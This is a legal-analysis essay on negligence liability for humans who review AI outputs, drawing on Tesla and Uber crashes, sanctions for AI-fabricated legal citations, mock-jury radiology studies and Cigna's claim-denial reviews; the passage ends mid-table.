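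Defendants can sometimes use evidence of their good habits. In a case from Washington state, a teacher lost her grip on a piñata bat and hit a first-grade pupil. Many witnesses testified that she was very careful about safety, and the appeal court allowed the jury to excuse her lapse. Claimants should be able to see a reviewer's bad test results if the reviewer can use good ones as a defence.

A court should give most weight to the reviewer's record from around the time of the lapse, because someone who catches 80% of planted errors over a year may still have been exhausted on the night in question. Proper rest and training shouldn't excuse a reviewer who still catches far fewer errors than competent colleagues do. She would be asking the court to judge her by her own best efforts, as Menlove did over his haystack.

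The reviewer also can't produce most of this evidence herself, because she can't plant errors in her own queue and the deployer usually owns the logs. An employer that has to pay for her negligence has a reason to keep records that might clear her. But if she is an independent contractor, the deployer may prefer to have no records, or only those that put the blame on her.

### When poor preparation causes the lapse

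Causation is hard to prove when a reviewer has not taken proper second-order precautions. In Cooter and Porat's example, a driver's poor preparation raises the chance of an accident from 3% to 4%. If an accident happens, it would probably have happened anyway, so on the usual standard of proof the poor preparation didn't cause it.

For a reviewer, the answer depends on how many extra errors she misses. In the earlier example, fatigue cut her catch rate from 80% to 50%. She would miss 20 of every 100 errors when rested and 50 when tired, so fatigue accounts for 30 of the 50 misses, and a patient could show that it probably caused his injury. If working without breaks cuts the catch rate only to 70%, the lack of breaks accounts for 10 of the 30 misses, and no patient could prove that his case was one of the 10.

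Cooter and Porat discuss several solutions without settling on one. Courts could presume that the poor preparation caused the accident, which would be simple. They could also award each patient a share of his loss, one third in the second case. Without such a rule, a reviewer could skip her breaks, lose the defence and still escape liability by arguing that she might have missed the error anyway.

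### The case against excusing lapses

If the defence succeeds, the injured person bears the loss. In the example, 40 people who did nothing wrong would bear $80,000 between them. A patient who can't work for a month is harmed just as much even if the physician had slept well and taken her breaks.

If the reviewer's lapse isn't negligent, the deployer isn't vicariously liable for it, and the patient needs another ground for suing the organisation that profited from the AI. This seems a stronger objection to the defence than any concern about letting reviewers off too lightly. It would be much weaker if the deployer had to compensate the patient anyway.

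Liability for lapses also discourages people from doing too much of a risky activity. Ordinary negligence law does this badly, because someone who takes reasonable care on each occasion pays nothing however often she exposes others to danger. But everyone sometimes lapses, so liability for lapses grows with the amount of work. At $8 per output, a deployer has to consider whether each extra output is worth producing. If the defence were allowed, a deployer that handled ten million outputs could injure 40,000 people without paying for any of the injuries. Fennell notices a similar problem with driving, where having driven many miles could even help the defendant by making one lapse look rarer.

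Cooter and Porat accept that the defence would encourage more of the activity. They would be readier to allow it for activities that benefit other people, such as medicine, than for driving. Fennell replies with an argument from the economist Steven Shavell. If an activity benefits others, the government can subsidise it directly, and there is no reason to think the benefit will happen to equal the cost of the excused accidents.

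Reviewers and deployers could also game the record. Fennell worries that a defence based on plans and routines would lead people to spend money on formal plans they don't follow. A reviewer might learn to recognise planted errors. A deployer might make her tick a box confirming that she feels rested. None of this would make anyone safer, and some of it would take time away from checking.

Strict treatment can also lead deployers to make improvements that no court would have thought to require. Suppose a drug-conflict alert costs $20,000 a year and would prevent 20 of the 40 misses. A deployer that pays for every lapse saves $40,000 by buying the alert, so it will buy it. If the defence is available, the deployer has that incentive only if it expects a court to treat the alert as part of reasonable preparation. A court that knew enough could set the standard correctly, but deployers will often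 know about such improvements long before judges do.

Calling a person negligent for a slip that nobody could always avoid seems harsh. Fennell answers that the law already holds clumsy people to a standard they can't meet, and that the real difficulty is how unevenly the cost falls. Most lapses cost nothing, but a few cost a fortune. Insurance can turn this into a predictable expense, which works well for a hospital but poorly for an uninsured contractor who approves outputs for a few dollars each. Insurance also doesn't remove the accusation of carelessness, which may matter more to a physician than the money.

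### Lapses and chosen shortcuts

These arguments for leniency apply only to people who were trying to take care. Cooter and Porat discuss a driver who swerves into a parked car. He says his foot slipped on the accelerator, while the parked car's owner says the driver was reaching for a cassette on the floor. The driver could use their defence if his foot slipped, but not if he chose to reach for the cassette.

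A catch rate alone can't distinguish a lapse from a choice not to look. Imagine a second reviewer who never misses an error in an output she examines, but who approves every fifth output unopened to save time. If errors are spread evenly, she catches 160 of the 200 and misses 40, the same as the first reviewer. But each check she skipped saved $10 and exposed someone to $40 of expected harm (2% of $2,000), so she was plainly negligent. The deployer could tell the two reviewers apart from its logs, which would show the 2,000 outputs she approved without opening.

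Some shortcuts are reasonable. For example, a moderator with a quota may be right to hurry through obvious spam. The Hand test suits such decisions well because she can weigh the risks and benefits in advance, which nobody can do with a lapse.

American courts are strictest about deliberate and serious risk-taking, and they often don't let juries excuse it. In Newing v. Cheatham (1975), one of Grady's examples, a pilot didn't check his fuel gauge for several hours, and the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone aboard. There was evidence that he had been drinking. The trial judge ruled him negligent without leaving the question to the jury, and California's highest court agreed.

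Habit makes some cases harder to classify. The testers who approved dangerous commands late in a coding session probably never decided to stop reading. They may have read the first few requests, skimmed the next few and then approved the rest without reading them, unaware of the change. A court could ask what a reviewer did once she realised she had stopped paying attention. If she can't remember the last ten outputs she approved, she can easily reopen them or take a break. The San Antonio driver had a choice once the car had warned him, whatever had first distracted him.

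## How have courts and mock juries judged people who relied on AI?

Courts have rarely had to decide whether someone who relied on an AI system was negligent. Injured people often sue the company instead, and most claims settle before trial. The closest evidence comes from a few fatal car crashes, hundreds of lawyers who filed invented citations, and experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors.

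### The driver who dropped his phone

In April 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in Benavides v. Tesla. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. This was the first federal jury verdict over such a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge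 Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Juries in two California state cases had sided with Tesla in 2023.

The jury assigned the driver 67% of the blame, even though the victims' lawyers had a reason to play down his fault. Each percentage point that moved from him to Tesla was worth about $1.3 million to their clients. The driver had already settled with the victims, so he wasn't a defendant and didn't have to pay anything more.

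But the verdict is a poor guide to how closely drivers must supervise automation. Reaching for a phone on the floor at 62 mph would be careless in any car, so the jurors didn't have to decide what an attentive supervisor would have noticed. The driver was also pressing the accelerator. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that he had overridden the car's safety features and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

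The victims' lawyers said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also said the name "Autopilot" was misleading, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The jury could accept all these arguments and still think the driver was careless.

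If the driver had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, his 67% share of the blame would have left him with nothing in most states, which deny damages to anyone who is more than half to blame for their own injury.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the losses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

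### The safety driver in Tempe

Unlike the Key Largo driver, who was using his own car, the woman behind the wheel of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was paid to monitor it. One night in March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver was looking down for most of that time, and a television show was streaming on her phone. The driver's lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was checking work messages on another phone. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers as a contributing factor. Some months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each test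 car.

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A year later, they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether losing attention during a long and mostly uneventful shift is a gross departure from reasonable care. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury considered the safety driver's conduct either.

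### The accelerator in Texas

In a more recent case, it isn't clear whether the driver was supervising the automation. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The local news site Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged the 44-year-old driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

The driver told police that he was using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a partial automation system that the driver must supervise. He said he had changed the music on the car's screen while making a food delivery and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The arrest affidavit gives his speed as 73 mph and states that he didn't touch the brake in the last minute before the crash. He denied feeling ill, and tests found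 no alcohol or common street drugs.

The car's data support only part of his account. In its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the NTSB found that he had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The speed limit was 30 mph.

If he pressed the pedal on purpose, he caused the dangerous speed himself rather than failing to catch the car's mistake. If he fainted with his foot on the pedal, the rule that excuses sudden illness might protect him. The data show where the pedal was but not why. The reason could decide the case, because manslaughter in Texas means recklessly causing a death, so prosecutors must prove that he knew about the danger and ignored it. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches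 may mean that he was impatient with the system, but they don't prove what he was doing that evening.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the data are already more useful than those from the two BlueCruise crashes, in which the cars recorded distracted drivers as attentive. This is because a car can measure pedal position directly but has to infer attention from the driver's eyes.

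### Lawyers who didn't look up the case

Courts have judged far more lawyers than drivers or doctors for relying on AI. Language models sometimes produce fake court decisions with plausible names and quotations. A lawyer who files a document drafted by AI is acting as its reviewer and approving it. In American federal courts, her signature certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

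Whether an error came from AI makes little difference to a lawyer's responsibility for it. In December 2025, a California appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over invented quotations and misstated cases. The judges thought it unnecessary to decide whether he had used AI, because "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief", according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). The court in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) took the same view of a former government lawyer who had drafted a brief with AI and not verified it.

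Using a reputable product is no excuse either. Research tools that search a legal database before answering still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In a 2026 case where a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, the federal Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even when a trusted company provides the tool.

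A lawyer who files invented citations is the clearest example of a reviewer skipping a cheap check. Suppose that looking up a case takes two minutes, which costs $10 at $300 an hour, and that each invented case costs the client and the other side a total of $3,000. The search catches almost every invented case, because the lawyer only has to see whether the case exists. So under the Learned Hand test, skipping the check is negligent if more than about one citation in 300 is invented. The 17% figure is a rate per question, not per citation, but even one-fiftieth of that rate would justify the check.

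Checking citations also doesn't depend on the lawyer's alertness, because a lawyer can work through the whole list without suspecting any of them. A radiologist, by contrast, can look straight at a faint shadow and fail to recognise it.

Checking that a real decision supports the argument takes longer. If reading the decision takes 20 minutes, the check costs $100, and on the same figures it is worth making only if more than one citation in 30 is misleading. A lawyer who misdescribes a real case may therefore have a slightly better excuse than one who cites an imaginary case, although long before AI, lawyers were expected to read the cases they cited.

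Judges have had little sympathy for lawyers who were ill or short of time. Internet Cases' *Immigration attorney hit with sanctions for using Claude* describes a lawyer with a respiratory infection who was urgently trying to stop a client's deportation. He used AI to draft a brief and didn't verify the quotations. The other side had warned that some of them were fake, and the court found that he had either consciously avoided checking or deliberately ignored the warning. Illness might explain why he missed the errors at first, but it was a much weaker excuse after his opponent pointed them out.

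### When client and lawyer both fail to check

In Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center, the AI invented evidence rather than law. Dr. Pauliah was suing the medical center, which had asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. To oppose this, he and his lawyer filed a declaration of more than 40 pages that contained invented quotations from depositions, the sworn testimony witnesses give before trial.

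Dr. Pauliah admitted that he had used AI to draft at least part of the declaration and had signed it without reviewing it. His lawyer acknowledged responsibility for reviewing whatever his client had prepared. Each largely blamed the other for the false passages. Judge Carlton Reeves thought both were at fault. According to eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations from the Depositions in the Case* (2026), he ordered the lawyer to pay the other side $4,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations, and ordered Dr. Pauliah to pay $1,000.

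Each may have relied on the other to check, which is also a likely reason Swain and Guttmann expected so little of second checkers. The judge penalised both, and so did not have to decide whose job it was to check.

Opposing lawyers usually provide a further check, since they gain by exposing a fake citation, but that check can fail too. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi found AI-generated errors in both sides' filings in a dispute over legal fees and removed all four lawyers from the case, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports. She also barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

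Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of these cases, lists a Georgia murder case in which both the prosecutor and the trial judge relied on invented decisions. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled the judge's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

### How many lawyers, and how heavy the penalties

Charlotin's database contained 2,184 cases worldwide by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, counted the American entries that involved a lawyer:

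| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

People representing themselves account for 885 of the other American entries. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents by late October 2026. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes about 18% of them to lawyers and 64% to people representing themselves.

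More lawyers now use AI, and more opponents and judges look for invented cases, so the increase doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careless. Nobody knows how many errors people corrected in time. But after several years of embarrassing publicity, some lawyers still skip a two-minute check, even though the threat of a penalty should deter this kind of omission best.

One explanation may be that the penalties are usually small. By Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers (27%) record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000. Two lawyers in Oregon received the largest penalty, about $110,000, in a case the judge called "a notorious outlier" (ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*). A federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because she thought reprimands and modest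 fines were no longer enough (ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*).

### Why a sanction is not a finding of negligence

A judge sanctions a lawyer to protect the court, and doesn't need proof that anyone lost money. Under Rule 11, the judge decides whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable, which is close to the test for breach of duty in negligence. Judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the court, but they usually have to find bad faith first. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the judge fined the lawyers $5,000 after finding that they had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court. The court in *Fivehouse* similarly found that the lawyer had "knowingly" submitted invented quotations, although they were in the brief because he hadn't verified it.

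The penalty also depends heavily on what a lawyer does after someone notices the error. In February 2026, the federal Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In negligence law, however, honesty afterwards doesn't change whether she took enough care beforehand or reduce the client's loss.

A client can sue a careless lawyer for malpractice, a negligence claim, but suits over fake citations seem to be very rare so far. The client would normally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have got a better result. That is difficult when the opponent exposed the fake citation before the judge relied on it, or when the lawyer cited a fake case because no real one supported the argument.

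Clients can suffer even when the lawyer's fine is small. In a class action described in Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026), a magistrate judge fined the plaintiff's lawyer only $250 for citing invented case law but also found him inadequate to represent the class. That finding delayed the settlement for the whole class. A few months' delay is a loss, but each member's share of it may be too small to be worth a lawsuit.

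### Mock jurors and radiologists

Doctors' cases take years to reach trial, so researchers have tried to predict how juries will treat a radiologist who disagrees with an AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a short written account of a lawsuit. In one version, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about an AI system and asked them whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

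| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it calls clear are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly when the AI had found it than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist about as harshly as when there was no AI.

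Hearing about the AI's error rates made participants much more lenient in the brain bleed case. The effects were smaller in the cancer case, and with only about 136 people in each group, they could easily be due to chance. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it doesn't.

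### What the error rates are worth as a defence

A high rate of false alarms is a weaker excuse than these participants seem to have thought. Even if half of the flagged scans are normal, the other half show a bleed, so a flag is a serious warning. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of normal scans, and that she and the AI make their mistakes independently. Of 200 flagged scans, 100 have a bleed, and she misses 10 of them. She also clears 95 of the 100 normal scans, so about one in ten of the 105 flagged scans she clears has a bleed.

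In the experiment, a doctor was waiting to give the patient a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. With a one in ten chance of a bleed, asking a colleague for a quick second opinion would easily be worth the effort. The Hand test would probably require more of this radiologist than participants did, unless the delay was dangerous.

A low rate of missed abnormalities can be a better defence, because a bleed missed by an AI that rarely misses them was probably hard to see. But jurors can learn little from the 1% figure unless they know how common bleeds are. If 10% of scans show a bleed, an AI with that figure finds roughly nine in ten bleeds. If only 1% do, an AI that called every scan clear would have the same figure.

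Lawyers will choose whichever error rate helps their client, so a judge who admits one should also require the other figures needed to interpret it, including how common the condition is and how many abnormalities a competent radiologist would miss.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues tested another possible defence in 2026. They told 282 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and concluded both times that there was no bleed.

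Participants found a breach in 106 of 142 cases (nearly 75%) when the radiologist had read the scan once, and in 74 of 140 (53%) when she had read it twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The second figure is close to the 56% found without AI in the earlier experiment, so the extra reading removed most of the increase in breach findings associated with disagreeing with the AI.

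Reading a scan twice is more careful, and forming a view before seeing the AI's output is a sensible protection against automation bias. But a radiologist who has decided that a scan is normal may be reluctant to change her mind, and a court can't easily tell whether she really reconsidered it. A hospital could adopt double reading because it looks good to juries, without knowing whether it helps patients. The study doesn't show whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI has missed something.

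### How far to trust mock juries

The participants in both studies were lay people who read a few paragraphs, heard no experts and had no other jurors to argue with. In the 2026 study, they were told that radiologists must use the skill and care ordinarily used by other radiologists, but not how often competent radiologists miss such bleeds. Doctors win most real American malpractice trials that reach a verdict, whereas more than half of the participants sided with the patient even when there was no AI.

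The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages, because everything else in the story stayed the same. Real juries might magnify the differences. If jurors were drawn at random from the same population as the participants, the share of 12-person juries with a majority for the patient before discussion would rise from about 56% without AI to about 92% when the AI had found the bleed. Discussion and expert evidence could then change some jurors' minds.

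### Reasons to agree with the AI

A radiologist who knows about these results has a reason not to contradict an AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high" and that patients then face anxiety and further tests as a result (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*).

Suppose a radiologist has examined a flagged scan carefully, sees nothing, and thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the AI is right. A follow-up scan costs $500, and a missed abnormality causes a $50,000 loss. The follow-up would prevent only $250 of expected harm, so she wouldn't be negligent under the Hand test if she skipped it. But she doesn't pay for the follow-up, and patients hardly ever sue over a scan that turns out normal. If she skips it and the AI was right, its flag will be evidence against her. It is therefore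 safest for her to order the scan, as two of the radiologists in Kim's aneurysm study seem to have realised.

An earlier experiment suggests that treatment decisions create a similar incentive. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or unusual treatment. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not show similar leniency to doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

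Tobia's participants seem to have valued both standard practice and agreement with the AI. When the AI's advice departs from standard practice, a doctor can follow only one of them. Tobia's and Bernstein's results together suggest that jurors won't usually punish doctors for following advice just because it came from an AI, and that rejecting the advice can be riskier than following it.

Deferring to the AI is sometimes the right decision, as it usually was in the Beijing knee experiment. But if a radiologist overrules ten AI alarms and nine of them were false, only the patient whose alarm was true has a reason to sue.

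The pressure is also strongest where it is less needed, on scans that the AI has flagged, which already have the radiologist's attention. When the AI had called a scan clear, Bernstein's participants judged the radiologist about as they would have if she had used no AI, so the AI gives her no additional legal reason to search that scan harder. Yet Taib's experienced readers did much worse with the AI than without it on scans that it had called clear.

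## When is the fault in the design of the review and not in the reviewer?

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on decisions other people made before she started reviewing. The deployer decides how many outputs she handles in an hour and what happens to her if she rejects too many. The developer usually decides what appears on her screen. If those decisions make careful checking impossible, a court that blames her for a missed error leaves the cause in place, and her replacement will probably miss the same kind of error.

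### Two accidents blamed on operators

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and let more water drain away, and the backup supply was useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed that. The operators also had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so they judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.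 Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse. But she objects that blaming them leaves out the managers, who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe, and the designers, who had left the operators to guess the water level.

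Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

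Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned under that standard.

Elish doesn't think every operator ends up as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's failure. In the 1980s, for example, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the screen wrongly indicated that the machine hadn't delivered a dose. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, so her argument isn't a defence in itself.

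To blame the design in a particular case, a reviewer would need to show that she had little control over the result and that she took more than her share of the blame. It would count against her if the screen gave her accurate information, if she had time to act on it and the authority to stop the system, or if colleagues in the same position usually coped. By these measures, the operators at Three Mile Island have a better case than the Air France pilots, because they had misleading information about the water. The pilots faced confusing warnings, but Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from a stall. Their best excuse is that the two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated planes.

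### A reviewer as a seal of approval

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and to blame front-line staff when the tools fail.

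Suppose a city's caseworkers wrongly refuse benefits to 2% of applicants. A supplier offers a tool that wrongly refuses 5%, which the city would normally turn down. But the supplier adds a review by a caseworker, which should catch 80% of the errors and bring the rate down to 1%, so the city buys the tool. In practice, the caseworkers catch only 20% of the errors, and 4% of applicants are wrongly refused. That is twice the original rate, even though the review catches some errors, because the city would not have bought the tool without the review.

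The caseworkers may also be blamed whatever they do. Htin points out that a social worker will be criticized for ignoring the data if they override a child welfare algorithm before a tragedy, and for enforcing bias if they follow a biased recommendation. Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. According to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, American policymakers have mostly taken the opposite approach, and human review is quickly becoming their default safeguard for government AI.

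Part of the trouble is that organisations often don't decide what the reviewer is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a habit, going back to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts, of dividing work between people and machines according to what each does better. They call this a trap, because putting a person and a machine together creates a new system with problems of its own. They distinguish nine roles that the person might have:

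| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch and fix errors |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Make sure a human deals with the people affected |
| Accountability | Take responsibility for the result |
| Stand-in | Show that a human took part |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
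| Warm body | Keep a human in a job |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system |

Catching errors is the main purpose of only the first role, and part of the purpose of the second. A deployer may appoint a reviewer mainly to have a name on the file, and a court may then judge her as if her job had been to catch errors. The court should consider the job she actually had, including the time and information she was given. If the deployer told customers or regulators that she was catching errors but gave her only what she needed to sign, the deployer misled them, not the reviewer.

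Liability can also shrink the reviewer's role. Crootof and her co-authors cite a 2019 prediction by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, who feared that once diagnostic AI becomes good enough, malpractice law will treat following it as the standard of care. Doctors would then stay in the process but defer to the AI more and more, and gradually lose the skill they need to object.

Reviewers also differ in how much they can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) gives the example of route-planning software. A driver who sees one route can only accept or reject it, one who sees several can choose between them, and one who plans the route with the software can influence every stage. Chiodo and colleagues think a person who can only stop a system or let it proceed may be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to object.

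Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of review into five groups, by whether the problem lies in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human or outside pressures. Any of these failures can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong output, so her approval is weak evidence of where the failure began. The groups also overlap. Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue as a human failure, but the deployer's schedule may have caused it.

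### 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a medical claim is one for which it covers the procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, who can sign a denial. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reports, citing company documents, that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

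At about 1.2 seconds each, the Cigna doctors' 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to an excerpt in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. At one minute each, those denials would have taken 1,000 hours, about six times a normal month's work. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims at a time took ten seconds (Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

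Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, it calls the 1.2-second allegation inaccurate. It says that PxDx speeds up approvals, that doctors could look at the procedure, diagnosis and coverage policy before signing, and that they would overturn a denial on appeal if a patient showed that the treatment was necessary. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

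The short time spent on each claim doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, reviewing each of the 300,000 claims for one minute would have cost $1 million, or $3.33 per claim. If a wrong denial costs a patient $200 and a one-minute review catches half of them, the review is worth its cost when more than about 3.3% of denials are wrong. Cigna says it had a right to deny these claims. If nearly all the denials were correct, a longer review would have prevented little financial harm.

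But the patients also complain that Cigna promised them a doctor's decision and didn't provide one, and that complaint would hold even if every denial was correct. A doctor who only confirms that two codes don't match repeats a comparison the system has already made. To add anything, she would need to open the patient's file, and nobody could do that properly for 60,000 patients a month.

If ProPublica's figures are right, the main fault is in the design. But a doctor could still have refused to sign. A doctor who approved 50 denials with one click chose to do so, and would have known that she hadn't considered the patients individually. How much blame she deserves depends partly on what Cigna told her signing meant.

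The patients sued Cigna companies in California, not the doctors, and their claims are not for negligence. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits but let some of the patients continue with two other claims. One is that Cigna broke its duty of loyalty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. The other is under California's unfair competition law and is based partly on a state rule that licensed physicians must decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

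No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

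### Who could prevent the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This "cheapest cost avoider" then has a reason to work out which precautions are worth taking, so a court doesn't have to.

Htin applies the idea to AI and concludes that the developer should usually pay. A developer can make a system easier to understand once for all users, while each user of an opaque system has to check it separately. How far this holds depends on what each party could change. The reviewer in the earlier example handles 10,000 outputs a year, 200 of them wrong, and misses 40 errors that each cause a $2,000 loss. Suppose 50 deployers use the same system, each with a reviewer like her.

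| Who acts | What they change | Cost per year | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Carefully checks every approved output again | $98,400 | At most 40 | At least $2,460 |
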